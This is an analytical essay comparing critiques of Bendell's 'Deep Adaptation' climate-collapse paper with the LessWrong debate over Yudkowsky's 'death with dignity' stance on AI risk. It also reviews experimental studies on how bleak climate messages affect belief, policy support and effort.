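Michael Mann, who had criticised bleak climate journalism in 2017, was harsher about Bendell. He told the BBC that "Deep Adaptation" was "pseudo-scientific nonsense" and that its "doomist framing" would lead people to the same inaction as outright denial. He said fossil fuel interests love this framing, and called Bendell a poster child for "crypto-denialism". Myles Allen, a climate scientist at Oxford, said many people were already using such catastrophism to argue that cutting emissions was pointless.

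Nicholas, Hall and Colleen Schmidt argued that if governments were certain to fall apart soon, it would make no sense to practise civil disobedience against them. Protest is worthwhile, they wrote, because governments could still protect people and are failing to. They also feared that activists who expected the end would stop planning for the decades of work needed to change energy, industry and finance. Deniers could use Deep Adaptation's errors to dismiss the whole movement as alarmist, and scientists would find it harder to support activists in public or in court. They conceded that some people find Deep Adaptation a relief, because it acknowledges how little governments are doing about a danger those people can see. But they cited a survey that linked belief in unstoppable climate change to less action against it.

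Bendell answered that many people who expected collapse were taking part in civil disobedience, and that having nothing to lose had given them strength. He also noted that Karl Marx predicted capitalism would collapse under its own contradictions, and that Marx's followers did both good and terrible things but did not become apathetic. He could find no case of a journalist challenging Extinction Rebellion about his paper, and he cited other research in which alarming messages motivated people. In *Let's tell the moodsplainers they're wrong and then get back to work* (2023), he wrote that optimism about the environment can itself be demotivating.

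The logical argument works only if the purpose of protest is to prevent collapse altogether. People who think collapse is certain can still demand that governments make it less deadly, by securing food supplies or closing dangerous factories. They can also demand deep cuts in emissions, because 3°C of warming would do more harm than 2.5°C. Nicholas and his co-authors themselves wrote that collapse comes in degrees and that "it always makes sense to keep fighting". The word "inevitable" still matters in practice, because activists have limited time and will use it on what they think they can change.

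Bendell particularly disliked the word "doomism". He called it an undefined, pejorative label that discourages people from looking into the ideas it describes. He also thought it inaccurate, because the end of industrial consumer societies would not be "doom" for the hundreds of millions of people who suffer under the present global system. He is right that the label groups him with McPherson, whose belief in imminent extinction he does not share. His argument about people who suffer under the present system is less convincing, because poor people would have the least protection from the hunger and violence he had forecast. He also wrote that the real defeatists are people who cannot bear to consider the end of consumer society, because they give up on thinking about it.

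In *I read Michael Mann's The New Climate War* (2021), a supporter at Another End of the World complained that none of the critics had engaged with the nuance of the position. One nuance is that a person can prepare for collapse without being sure it will happen. Rupert Read disagreed with Bendell about collapse but still edited the 2021 anthology with him. Preparing on those terms is not giving up, just as a town can plan an evacuation without giving up its sea wall. The 2020 edition opened the agenda to such people, which answered much of the objection to the movement but not the objection to Bendell's own view, which was still that collapse is inevitable.

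### Whether preparation takes effort from structural change

The author Jeremy Lent made a more political argument in April 2019, in an article asking readers what they would say to their grandchildren. He accepted the dire assessment of the planet's condition and blamed an economy that depends on endless growth. He thought only a movement strong enough to restructure that economy could prevent the worst. If enough people turned to preparing for doom, he argued, they would weaken the movement and make the forecast self-fulfilling. He wanted "Deep Transformation" instead of Deep Adaptation.

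Lent's main example was Britain in May 1940, when some members of the War Cabinet wanted to negotiate with Hitler because defeat looked certain. Lent, who was born into a Jewish family, believed he owed his existence to those who fought on. He also rejected Bendell's comparison of civilisation to a dying patient. Doctors know the prognosis of terminal cancer from thousands of cases, but nobody has watched thousands of global civilisations push their planets to breaking point. Lent asked whether readers would tell their mother to prepare for death if a doctor said that her cancer was unique and that some treatments might work.

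This is a good objection to certainty, and Bendell answered it poorly. In his reply, which Resilience published with Lent's full text, he said that "inevitable" was closer to his "felt reality" than "likely". He thought people who said "likely" might be taking comfort from the chance that collapse would not happen. But Lent was asking about that chance, and a person's feelings cannot show whether it exists.

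Bendell had a better answer to the charge that Deep Adaptation is a self-fulfilling prophecy. He called the charge conjecture, since Lent offered no evidence that preparation reduces other kinds of effort. He argued that neglecting preparation could itself defeat climate policy. If the power failed across a cold country in midwinter, people would burn coal, and a society at war over food would burn a lot of fuel. He compared Deep Adaptation to a "strategic retreat", and said that working on both adaptation and emissions avoided betting everything on one outcome. The scholar Vanessa Machado de Oliveira made a related argument to Grist in 2026, saying that people who have never worked through their feelings about loss will be too stunned to coordinate when it comes.

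Even so, people who spend time on a vegetable garden have less time for campaigning. Lent's worry is justified if the people who prepare would otherwise have campaigned, and mistaken if they would have done nothing or if preparing draws them into politics. He had some grounds for concern, because the rules of the movement's main Facebook group discouraged discussion of cutting emissions. Bendell replied that climate campaigns don't want all their members' posts to be about adaptation either, and that people may reasonably keep one small space for one subject.

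### Whether the paper neglects justice

Nicholas, Hall and Colleen Schmidt searched the 13,181 words of the 2018 paper for "justice", "equality", "racial" and "colonial", and found none of them. They thought this left only two ways to read it. If rich countries will collapse only after poorer ones have suffered far worse, then telling Western readers to prepare amounts to saving the people who are already safest. If everyone faces the same doom, the paper ignores that poor people will suffer most from a crisis that rich people mostly caused. They wrote in *Is Deep Adaptation flawed science?*, a shorter version of their critique in The Ecologist, that the paper treats the world as one group of "equally-doomed people".

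The three activists also asked who was responsible. Oil companies, trade associations and think tanks had spent years spreading doubt about the science and defeating climate agreements. Discussing the failure of environmentalism without mentioning them, the activists wrote, was like blaming soldiers for losing a battle in which they were outnumbered ten to one. A forecast of inevitable destruction can also excuse the people causing it. If the Amazon is bound to die, there seems to be less reason to support the Indigenous communities defending it from loggers and miners.

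Bendell replied that he had written for managers in rich countries, that he had worked on social development at the United Nations, and that the Deep Adaptation Forum had since started a group on diversity and decolonisation. He also found it repugnant to suggest that people would defend Indigenous rights only if doing so helped the climate. As an example of solidarity, he later told Grist that when pandemic lockdowns stranded migrant construction workers near Auroville in India, the local Deep Adaptation group quickly organised help for them.

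These replies defend Bendell and the movement better than they defend the paper. He added the passage supporting Indigenous resistance in the 2020 edition, but he also wrote in its opening note that the paper does not address poverty, rights, racial justice or decolonisation, and referred readers to his other writings. None of the four questions is about who should pay, or what rich countries owe to poorer ones that are already losing homes and harvests, so a council in a wealthy country could answer all four thoughtfully without considering anyone abroad.

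The two sides disagree about responsibility. Bendell thought that having opponents to blame lets people overlook their own part in an exploitative system. That may be a useful warning for a group examining its own conduct, but it is less useful to a campaign against an oil company, which needs to identify who is blocking a law before it can stop them.

### Deep Adaptation as a spiritual movement

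Four days after the openDemocracy essay appeared, the environmental scholar Adrian Ivakhiv (2020), in *Deep Adaptation & its critics*, suggested that both sides were partly missing the point. He saw Deep Adaptation as a spiritual movement, a term he used broadly and approvingly. Bendell's followers reject the belief that consumer society can go on for ever, much as Buddhists, early Christians and Gnostics began by rejecting the illusions of their own societies and then tried to live differently. Such a change takes time, inner effort and a supportive community, and an argument about Arctic methane doesn't start or stop it.

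Ivakhiv thought the movement had created its own difficulty by basing this change on a forecast that evidence could refute. Applicants to its Facebook group had to affirm that social breakdown was highly likely or already under way. He suggested dropping the forecast and asking instead whether the values that hold this society together are worth keeping. He also warned Bendell that defensiveness is the first sign that a spiritual movement is becoming rigid.

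Lefroy was much harsher, writing that the movement became a "doomsday cult" when it banned debate on whether near-term human extinction was inevitable. The ban is poor evidence for this, because a group that wanted to keep its members in terror would be unlikely to choose the rules Bendell describes. He says the group excluded all arguments about climate science, including arguments for extinction, and did not allow members to use extinction as a reason for disengaging.

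Ivakhiv's reading explains why so many people stayed with Deep Adaptation after scientists criticised the paper, and his suggestion would protect much of what they valued. A person can ask what to keep and what to let go of without knowing whether society will collapse. But anyone deciding whether to quit a career or move away from the coast still needs an answer to that factual question.

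## The charge that "death with dignity" is defeatist

Bendell's critics mostly attacked his forecast. Many people in AI safety doubted Yudkowsky's forecast too, but the leading critics of his April 2022 post granted it for the sake of argument. The commenter AI_WAIFU objected "regardless of the odds of success". Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, asked readers to assume that humanity would very probably fail to solve alignment in time. Jeffrey Ladish also reasoned from Yudkowsky's premises. All three objected to the attitude he recommended, so proving that the danger was as great as he believed would not have answered them.

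### A goal that feels like giving up

AI_WAIFU opened with an obscene dismissal, which Turner later quoted with approval. The commenter then argued that, whatever the best course of action, trying to help humanity die with dignity is emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a wonderful future, which the commenter jokingly pictured as a volcano lair with catgirls. If humanity survived, AI_WAIFU did not want to look back on having aimed for anything less. The commenter also predicted that the post would push people towards "ineffective doomerism", and ended by promising to make a careful plan and get to work.

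AI_WAIFU objected that people will work less if they are given a lesser goal, but did not deny that a dignity point is a real improvement in the odds. For example, a student who expects to fail an exam may revise less if a teacher says to fail respectably, even if the teacher's advice on how to revise is excellent.

AI_WAIFU also thought Yudkowsky had abandoned the spirit of his own fiction. In his *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Harry builds a rocket to escape a prison, and another reader of the post wanted to be like him. One commenter answered that such characters have magic and do not exist, so their attitude cannot show anyone how to behave. Another replied that their authors designed them to show how a rational hero should act, so readers could treat them as arguments about real life. That is fair, but an author can also make a hero's defiance succeed.

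Vaniver defended the post with a story about someone who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. Evidence mounts that it cannot work, but the stakes seem too high for the inventor to give up, and eventually all the inventor's plans depend on time travel being possible. An inventor who settled for flying cars could make sane plans again. The story is a good argument for facing facts, but it fits AI badly in one respect, because people who expect extinction have no lesser project to turn to.

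Another commenter quoted a saying attributed to the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, that to win any battle you must fight as if you are already dead. The commenter said that no longer having to believe in success felt like noticing the ground underfoot, and made it easier to think creatively. The commenter also found life more joyful this way, and Turner replied that he did too, except during some periods of his life. Turner was willing to face a grim forecast, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about what to aim for afterwards.

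### Turner's locked vault

Turner asked readers to imagine that their mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault and that they know nothing about burglary. In his paraphrase, Yudkowsky would advise them not to expect to open the vault, but to look for dignified plans, which would work if the door had been badly installed. Turner would instead look for a plan that gets her out. He thought he could do this while remembering how poor the odds were, and that it would make him more likely to find even the dignified plans.

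Turner supported this with "Trying to Try", an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky warned that people who only want to try are easily satisfied. Someone who wants a million dollars and has one dollar left after lunch can buy a lottery ticket and claim to have done their best. People can just as easily believe they have maximised their chance of success with the available resources, because they decide which resources count as available and can always invent a worse plan for comparison. Yudkowsky thought that only people who want the result itself will make the full effort. Turner said he was not trying to catch Yudkowsky in a contradiction, but he considered the older attitude healthier.

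By Yudkowsky's definition, a plan earns dignity only if it makes the door more likely to open. Two people with a complete list of plans would therefore choose the same one, even if one wanted dignity and the other wanted to rescue their mother. But nobody has a complete list, and someone content with a dignified attempt may stop after an hour at the lock, while someone who needs the door open goes on to look for a ventilation shaft, the architect's drawings and a locksmith. Dignity points make it easier to stop early because nobody can measure humanity's log odds of survival, so a researcher who claims a point may never find out that the work achieved nothing.

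Turner's own rule, to search only for plans that "actually win", also has a weakness. Taken literally, it rules out work that cannot succeed by itself but could help other work succeed sooner. Yet he recommended a good deal of such work. He wanted people to list possible miracles by probability, work out what each would require, and train many researchers to match, even if nobody yet saw a promising line of research. He also wanted more people to learn to manage research organisations, and large cash prizes for ideas about institutions that could help.

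He reasoned that the useful early steps are similar for many goals, since people nearly always benefit from gathering resources and building strength. Good plans for a world that is probably doomed therefore look much like good plans for a hopeful one. Yudkowsky also wanted people to be ready for a miracle, so the two men disagreed less about what to do than the vault suggests.

Turner did disagree with Yudkowsky about newcomers, complaining that Yudkowsky had little advice for people who wanted to enter the field. Turner would tell them that the situation was bleak and that each of them had a low chance of saving the world. He would then advise those who still wanted to help to master deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, and to practise clear thinking. Otherwise, someone might make a breakthrough and find too few people able to develop it, which Turner thought would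 be truly undignified.

Turner wrote the first part of his essay for people who might respond to the forecast by giving up. He asked readers to suppose that ten years remain and some people decide to take any job they like and spend the time with their families. He said he would feel "like a cornered animal", and that if a miracle did come, nobody would be left to use it. But he did not want people to exhaust themselves or work out of guilt. He imagined a community that stayed lively, formed deep friendships and tried to do better than the rest of society at things like childcare.

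One reader agreed with most of this but warned that people set on winning can forget how little of the situation they see. The reader had already made the same objection to Ladish's alternative.

### Playing to your outs

Ladish took his alternative from a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix about the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is an event that would still let a losing player win, such as drawing a particular card or having the opponent fail to draw one. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he explained that a player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose, and should instead choose an out and prepare for it, even if it is unlikely. Suppose a player will lose unless the next card is one of three in a deck of 40. The chance of drawing one is 7.5 per cent, but the player should prepare for it, even if this means losing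 faster when it doesn't come.

Ladish thought his own phrase was a better name for Yudkowsky's strategy. "Dying with dignity" made him picture a terminally ill patient who is peaceful but has stopped fighting. His phrase came from card games, where a good player facing long odds knows that most draws lose, but keeps watching for a chance and stops trying only when the game is over. Ladish also wanted to keep hope, because thinking about a glorious future helped him get up in the morning. He was very confident that Yudkowsky's phrase was wrong for him, somewhat confident that his own would help people like him, and not very confident that it would suit people in general.

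Several readers objected that card players can often work out their outs, while nobody knows all the ways in which humanity might survive. People who play to the outs they can think of may spoil others without noticing. Suppose a researcher knows of one route to survival with a 2 per cent chance, and routes nobody has thought of add another 6 per cent. A drastic political campaign would double the first chance to 4 per cent but halve the second to 3 per cent. A researcher who counts only the known route would think the chance of survival had doubled, when the total had fallen from 8 to 7 per cent. If the unknown routes had added only 1 per cent, the same campaign would have raised the total from 3 to 4.5 per cent. The researcher therefore cannot judge the campaign without a rough estimate of the chance that unknown routes add.

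Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find and said he didn't know of any. He thought playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for them, whether in alignment methods, very talented researchers, or policies that would allow more time. He expected any successful plan to need several things to go right, but thought people could reasonably work on one of them even if they doubted the others would happen. People who work this way avoid the mistake of treating an unlikely assumption as true, because they still know that the whole plan will probably fail.

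But one critic replied that if the advice is only to learn more about the game, people should drop the slogan. The critic had a point, because looking for unknown opportunities usually means keeping options open, while a card player who plays to an out gives up other options for one chance.

Some readers also worried about rash schemes. In most games the worst win is better than the best loss, so a player can ignore what must be sacrificed to win. One commenter under Ladish's post pointed out that in life, a drastic act might be worth a lot of pain if it improved the chance of survival by 2 per cent, but perhaps not if it improved it by 0.02 per cent. Someone who follows the slogan would do it in either case if it were the best out available. Ladish had written that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, but the commenter replied that the relevant question is whether the plans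 most likely to work are crazy or violent.

Another reader pointed out that a plan that does huge damage is much easier to devise than one that solves alignment, so a slogan that helped most people could do harm overall if it misled a few. Ladish accepted the concern but said that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, citing the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The example is only partly reassuring, because the cult still killed more than a dozen people when it released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

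One commenter imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected even sensible ones to work at cross purposes. For example, one might publicly attack an AI company while another was trying to win its managers' trust. The word "dignity" at least suggests caution, but the same commenter thought "die with dignity" was a bad slogan and proposed "die fighting with dignity". Others suggested "die with honor" and the acronym DISCO. Another reader said that any phrase beginning "Dying with" sounds as though you have given up on not dying.

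A few people preferred Yudkowsky's version. One expected that if humanity survives, it will be through a last-minute miracle, when AGI is close and impossible to ignore. People who have already come to terms with their probable death may then be steadier than people who avoided the thought because it discouraged them. Ladish's player might be steady too, but only after accepting the long odds.

### Changing one's psychology, beliefs or goals

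*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short summary on LessWrong, explains why people might need any of these slogans. When people think nothing they do has a decent chance of working, they often do nothing instead of whatever has the best chance. They can avoid this in three ways. They can change their psychology so that poor odds no longer stop them, which would be ideal but is very hard. They can persuade themselves that some action makes survival likely. Or they can do as Yudkowsky proposed and change their goal from humanity's survival to improving the odds of it.

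The summary's author explains that Yudkowsky preferred changing one's goal to adopting a false belief, because a false belief distorts other beliefs. A researcher who insists that a project will succeed may then misjudge how fast AI is advancing or how much help the project needs. Changing the goal leaves the researcher's beliefs about the world intact. The author admits that aiming for dignity resembles trying to try, the same fault that Turner found in it, but considers this the smaller distortion. A commenter compared it to soldiers in a hopeless battle who resolve to fight to their last breath rather than tell themselves that a miracle will save them.

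Yudkowsky changed only the goal in which he invested his emotions. His three critics wanted to work hard for survival despite the odds, and said they could. Turner wrote that feelings are not beliefs, and that people can feel strong and give the problem everything they have without expecting a rosy future.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum described reaching a similar state, partly through meditation, and compared it to playing video games in which the enemies always win in the end, yet people play hard and enjoy themselves. The writer got there by no longer wanting the sense of doom to go away, but admitted to explaining poorly how to do this. That fits the summary's warning that people find it hard to change their psychology.

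In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), the LessWrong writer Ruby Bloom recalled Yudkowsky claiming that most people, though not Yudkowsky himself, cannot work hard on a plan they feel has less than a 70 per cent chance of success. If that is right, people who say humanity has a 3 per cent chance and still work hard may secretly feel that the chance is much higher. Someone pursuing dignity points has less need to deceive themselves, because their chance of earning one might well be above 70 per cent. But Bloom was recalling a Facebook thread or a tweet and gave no data for the figure. AI_WAIFU and Ladish both said they found survival a more motivating goal than dignity, though they could not easily tell whether they were deceiving themselves in the way Bloom described.

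Bensinger said he loved both the post and AI_WAIFU's comment. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing sight of reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation. He did not recommend "death with dignity" to everyone. Because people's minds differ so much, he recommended trying several attitudes and keeping the ones that work.

Bensinger had found it important to go through a period of mourning, most memorably in October 2017, but he did not want to be in that mood during his daily tasks. He doubted that Ladish's slogan would have discouraged self-deception and unethical schemes as much as "death with dignity" did. But he expected that many people who had already absorbed those warnings would do better work if they thought about their outs from day to day.

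This is sensible advice, but people can test only part of it on themselves. They can tell which phrase motivates them to work. They will have more trouble noticing if it makes them overrate their plans, and they cannot learn from their own experience how it affects other readers.

Some of the dispute is only about words. One commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout Yudkowsky's post, which would hardly change its forecast, measure of progress or practical advice. The change would remove the image of a resigned patient, which was most of what bothered Ladish, but it would not address Turner's objection, because people can settle for a heroic attempt as easily as for a dignified one. Nor would a better word help people who cannot work without a good chance of success. The larger disagreement is about whether people work harder for a result they probably won't get or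 for a contribution they probably can make. The answer may differ from person to person, and the people arguing about it had little evidence beyond introspection and conversations with friends.

### The search for a better attitude

Bloom had published his first guide, *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, on 13 April 2022, less than two weeks after Yudkowsky's post. Impressive new AI systems, including Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, had also unsettled readers. Bloom was inclined to agree with Yudkowsky, but he told readers to work out their own expectations first, because the field had no consensus. He noted that Yudkowsky, Turner and Ladish had each described a different way to live with the forecast. He expected readers to need their own way, and asked only that it keep them in touch with reality. He also encouraged them to be gentle with themselves,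 and patient if they could not contribute at once.

Bloom also warned against rash schemes. As far as he knew, even the people who expected AGI soonest thought it was years away, so nobody had to act that week. He described the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people can each take the same irreversible step. If nine of them think it harmful and the tenth thinks it helpful, the tenth may take it anyway, and the group ends up acting on its most optimistic member's judgement. He therefore urged anyone planning political action to talk seriously with others in the field first. He thought that if nobody had tried a plan, it was probably because the plan was risky, not because nobody had thought of it. Consulting others would help people who play to their outs, because others may know of outs they have missed.

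So many people posted their ways of coping that Scammell and DivineMango collected them in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (2022) and updated the list a year later. They put Yudkowsky's post under emotional wellbeing and the replies by Ladish and Turner under determination. Duncan Sabien's essay on the list advises people to define victory as having done the best they could with what they had. This may console someone facing terrible loss, but it comes close to what Yudkowsky warned against in "Trying to Try". Another writer, John Wentworth, is drawn to the problem because it looks so hard, as he would be to a rickety ladder leading down into a dark tunnel. Scammell and DivineMango warn that an approach that is great for one person may be bad for another.

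By April 2025, Bloom thought his first guide had not fully explained how to live with the expectation that everything you value will be destroyed. He had become a parent and didn't know whether his daughter would reach adolescence. He compared the feeling to loving someone with a terminal illness, except that everyone has the illness.

Bloom's answer in the *Slow Guide* draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people make room for painful feelings instead of struggling against them. He accepts the feelings but not the situation that causes them. He thinks it is acceptable for people to change how they feel by improving the world or making their beliefs more accurate, but not by deceiving or distracting themselves. Bendell also wanted people to make room for grief, but he hoped they would come through it with new purposes, whereas Bloom wants to keep his old ones.

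Bloom divides his time between "harvesting" (enjoying good things now) and "sowing" (working for the future), because he needs some enjoyment to work well and the future may never come. He calls his work "creating space for miracles" and thinks humanity may have a 3 or 5 per cent chance of getting lucky, though he is unsure of the figure. Some readers thought he dwelt on doom too much. One compared it to obsessive-compulsive disorder and suggested that Bloom spend a few minutes privately arguing that the danger was close to zero.

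In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky described his own methods of coping. As an author, he considers it a cliché for a character to go mad as the world ends, and he refuses to follow it. He also reminds himself that the end of the world is not about him. Finally, he decides to stay sane and avoids telling himself that he will break down. None of these methods involves counting dignity points. He doubted that many readers could copy them and told readers to find their own, as Bensinger and Bloom had.

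One commenter replied that people also need to know what to do, because the end of the world is unlike anything they have prepared for and they may not know what a sane response would be. Someone answered with a "base plan" of staying still and dying quietly, which people could replace as soon as they thought of a better one. This is better than panic, but it is the resignation that Ladish heard in "dying with dignity". Another commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he was still working for a good outcome or had given up.

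*dying with whimsy*, a 2026 LessWrong post, echoes Yudkowsky's title but puts the odds of doom at 50:50 and predicts that AI will transform the world within one to four years. It tells readers to keep looking for useful work, but also to take the trip they have been putting off, sing karaoke and wear the cat ears they always wanted. One commenter liked this spirit but thought it counterproductive to speak of doom as if it were nearly certain, and named "Dying with Dignity" as another example of emotional advice that depends on such a forecast.

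On Yudkowsky's success curve, even odds would be a reason to work harder rather than spend more time on fun such as karaoke. The author's better reasons for having fun are that time may be short and that a person without influence can do little to change the outcome. Someone with influence over AI has less reason to follow the advice.

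## What experiments show about bleak messages and willingness to act

People debating "death with dignity" judged its effect on motivation mostly by introspection, while Bendell and his critics each cited studies that supported their own views. Psychologists have tested bleak messages, nearly always about climate change, on tens of thousands of people. Most of these messages described how grave the danger is. Bendell and Yudkowsky added that failure was nearly certain, which may affect people differently. Residents warned of a bad flood have a reason to fill sandbags. They lose that reason if they also hear that no wall of sandbags will hold, though they may still carry their belongings upstairs.

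### One gloomy message, four outcomes

The largest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared eleven ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the eleven or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the eleven was a deliberately gloomy text with pictures. It told people who worried mainly about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas that "you are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Those words come from Wallace-Wells's 2017 magazine article, so the experiment tested something close to what Mann and Steffen had objected to. The text was about how bad the consequences could be, not about whether people would fail to limit them.

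Participants then rated four statements about climate change and nine climate policies on scales from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a fact about eating less meat and dairy on social media. Finally, they could get trees planted by doing a tedious task. On each page of 60 numbers, they had to mark those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight.

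Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, reanalysed data from 51,224 of these people in 60 countries. They split each country's participants into a more liberal and a more conservative half. The table combines the two analyses.

| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message | Largest gain from any of the eleven |
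|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No significant gain in either political group | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies | No significant gain among liberals, a fall among conservatives | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share the fact | 12.1 per cent more | 12.1 per cent, from the gloomy message |
| Trees planted | Fewer, in both political groups | None |

The gloomy message increased sharing even among people who doubted climate change. But it reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. The harm was small, as the message's effects on liberals and conservatives differed by only 1.7 points out of 100.

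The tree-planting result matters most to the charge of defeatism because it is the only one of the four that measures work. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that gloom may have made planting a few trees seem futile. However, three other messages also reduced planting, including one that was hardly defeatist, which asked people to write to a child about what they were doing to protect the planet. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest, while the control group had to spend only ten seconds on a passage from Dickens, so people may have run out of patience. After the researchers adjusted for time, five messages appeared to increase planting, but the gloomy one did not. Half of all participants planted the full eight trees, which left little room for any message to increase effort.

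In a linked experiment, behavioural scientists tried to predict how the messages would affect Americans. No group of forecasters predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules such as assuming no effect. This is a reason to distrust anyone, whether Bendell's critic or his supporter, who is sure how bleak news affects people's efforts.

### Physical effort and nearby danger

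In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) gave 3,055 people from six of the countries a further task after the tree planting, in which working took no longer than resting. Each person made 24 choices between resting for ten seconds and clicking boxes on a screen for ten seconds, at 50 to 95 per cent of their own top speed. Working earned more money for charity than resting. Half the choices benefited a charity that cuts carbon emissions, and half benefited one that provides food.

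The control group was more willing to work for the food charity. The gloomy message shifted people's choices towards the climate charity by about 3 percentage points relative to the food charity. This is mild evidence against the claim that gloom reduces effort, but the measure is relative, so some of the shift could come from people doing less for the food charity. The effect also only narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance, and the researchers did not make that test stricter to account for comparing eleven messages. In a mathematical model that separated people's motivation from how consistently they chose, four messages increased motivation, but the gloomy one was not among them.

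One of those four asked people to read about recent disasters in their own region, then write about how climate change would affect their families and communities, as if it were happening that day. This exercise shifted choices by about 3.6 percentage points. In the larger study, it increased belief the most but also reduced tree planting.

This exercise is relevant to Bendell, who cited a 2015 review by McDonald and colleagues of research on "psychological distance", or how remote a threat feels. O'Hare and Murray, in *Predictors of Deep Behavioural Engagement in Climate Action Among Australian Adults*, list the review among works that link inaction in rich countries to people seeing the threat as distant, abstract and uncertain. Bendell's 2018 description of dry taps and hunger, addressed to "you", also makes the threat feel close. The experiments partly support him, since vivid, nearby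 danger need not paralyse people. But the participants imagined harm from climate change, and nobody told them that their society was bound to collapse.

### Hope, doubt and fatalism

Fatalism is the belief that an outcome is inevitable whatever a person does. *Barriers to public engagement with biodiversity conservation* notes that fatalists may care about a problem and still do nothing. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a model in 1992 that could explain why. Under this model, frightened people try to reduce a danger if they believe that a remedy exists and that they can carry it out. Otherwise, they try to reduce their fear, for example by avoiding the subject.

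On this model, the forecasts of Bendell and Yudkowsky should discourage work towards the original goal. But both men also offered readers something they could still achieve. Bendell's readers may be able to give a clinic its own power supply even if they cannot save industrial society, and Yudkowsky's may still earn a dignity point even if they cannot make survival likely. None of these studies tested the main question, which is whether the substitute motivates people as much as the original goal would have.

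*Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism* (Feldman and Hart, 2015) tested part of the model on a national sample. It compared a message about harmful climate impacts alone with messages that emphasised people's ability to take political action, the government's responsiveness or the chance that such action would work. People who felt more hopeful were also more inclined towards activism. This is evidence for pairing a warning with a remedy, but the comparison message omitted remedies rather than telling people that every remedy would fail.

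Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, came closer to studying the expectation of failure. In 2013 they asked 674 Americans who accepted that the world was warming what made them hopeful or doubtful that people could reduce it. Among those who answered, 17 per cent said they were not hopeful. The most common reason for doubt, given by 25 per cent, was that most people treat the problem as a low priority, and 18 per cent mentioned greed or money. Only 6 per cent said it was too late.

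The researchers used these answers to develop measures of four attitudes, which they then used in a survey of 1,310 people. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) gives examples of the statements.

| Attitude | Example | Policy support and political engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | "humanity will rise to the occasion" | Higher |
| False hope | Nature will take care of the problem | Lower |
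| Constructive doubt | "most people are unwilling to take individual action" | Higher |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans cannot affect the climate because "you can't fight Mother Nature" | Lower |

The survey did not measure Yudkowsky's or Bendell's position, so critics cannot simply treat the last row as evidence against Yudkowsky. He thinks alignment is solvable in principle but that people will not solve it in time. This is closer to constructive doubt, though far more pessimistic than the statement in the survey. Bendell is nearer to fatalism when he describes warming that may continue after emissions fall, but he still blames people for it and wants them to cut emissions. The survey also cannot show that an attitude causes action, because people who already take part in politics may be more likely to notice that others are unwilling to act.

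Marlon and colleagues found that constructive hope and constructive doubt interacted in predicting people's political intentions, and they suggest that the combination may be motivating. This fits Ladish's wish to keep hope while admitting the odds are long. They also describe earlier interviews at a climate march, where some people said they had no hope but had come from a sense of duty. Others had felt no hope until they saw how many people were there. Both responses fit Bendell's account. But the interviewers could not meet people who had lost hope and stayed at home, so they could not tell whether losing hope more often leads people to march or to stay away.

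*Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studied 418 British participants in the 63-country project. Those who felt more fear supported climate policies more, and those who felt more dread supported them less. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because participants reported their general mood at the end of the survey, not their feelings about the climate, and neither fear nor dread predicted how many trees they planted. All ten emotions in the study, together with gender, explained about 5 per cent of the variation in policy support.

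O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, studied headlines that exaggerate the threat of climate change, such as by replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". They trained about half of 521 British adults to recognise emotional manipulation, then showed all of them a simulated social media feed. People who found the doom headlines more manipulative intended to do less for the environment. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of manipulation was associated with intentions 0.13 points lower on a five-point scale. The researchers concluded that communicators should reconsider doom messages.

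Their experiment gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. The training raised the average manipulation rating from 4.40 to 5.34. If seeing manipulation discouraged people, intentions should have fallen by about 0.12 points, but they averaged 3.32 in the trained group and 3.28 in the other. A simpler explanation is that people less interested in climate action more readily call the headlines manipulative. Right-leaning participants, for example, also rated ordinary climate headlines as more manipulative. Everyone saw the doom headlines, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without them.

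### People who are already deeply involved

Most of these participants had no special commitment to the climate, but in 2021 O'Hare and Murray recruited 384 Australians largely through climate groups and professional contacts. Of these, 111 said they were acting "in a major way" through activism, work or lifestyle. Each additional point on a five-point scale of climate anxiety went with roughly double the odds of being in this group. Each additional point on the seven-point scales of duty to others and active hope had a similar association.

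Respondents also rated their agreement that climate change threatens human extinction, averaging 6.8 out of 7 in the deeply involved group and 5.8 among the rest, so people can take the threat seriously and still work hard. Agreement did not predict involvement once the researchers accounted for the other factors. People can also believe the threat is real without expecting efforts to prevent extinction to fail. Anxiety may lead people to activism, but activism may also make them anxious. Some of the link between hope and action is built in, because the hope questions were partly about steps people were willing to take.

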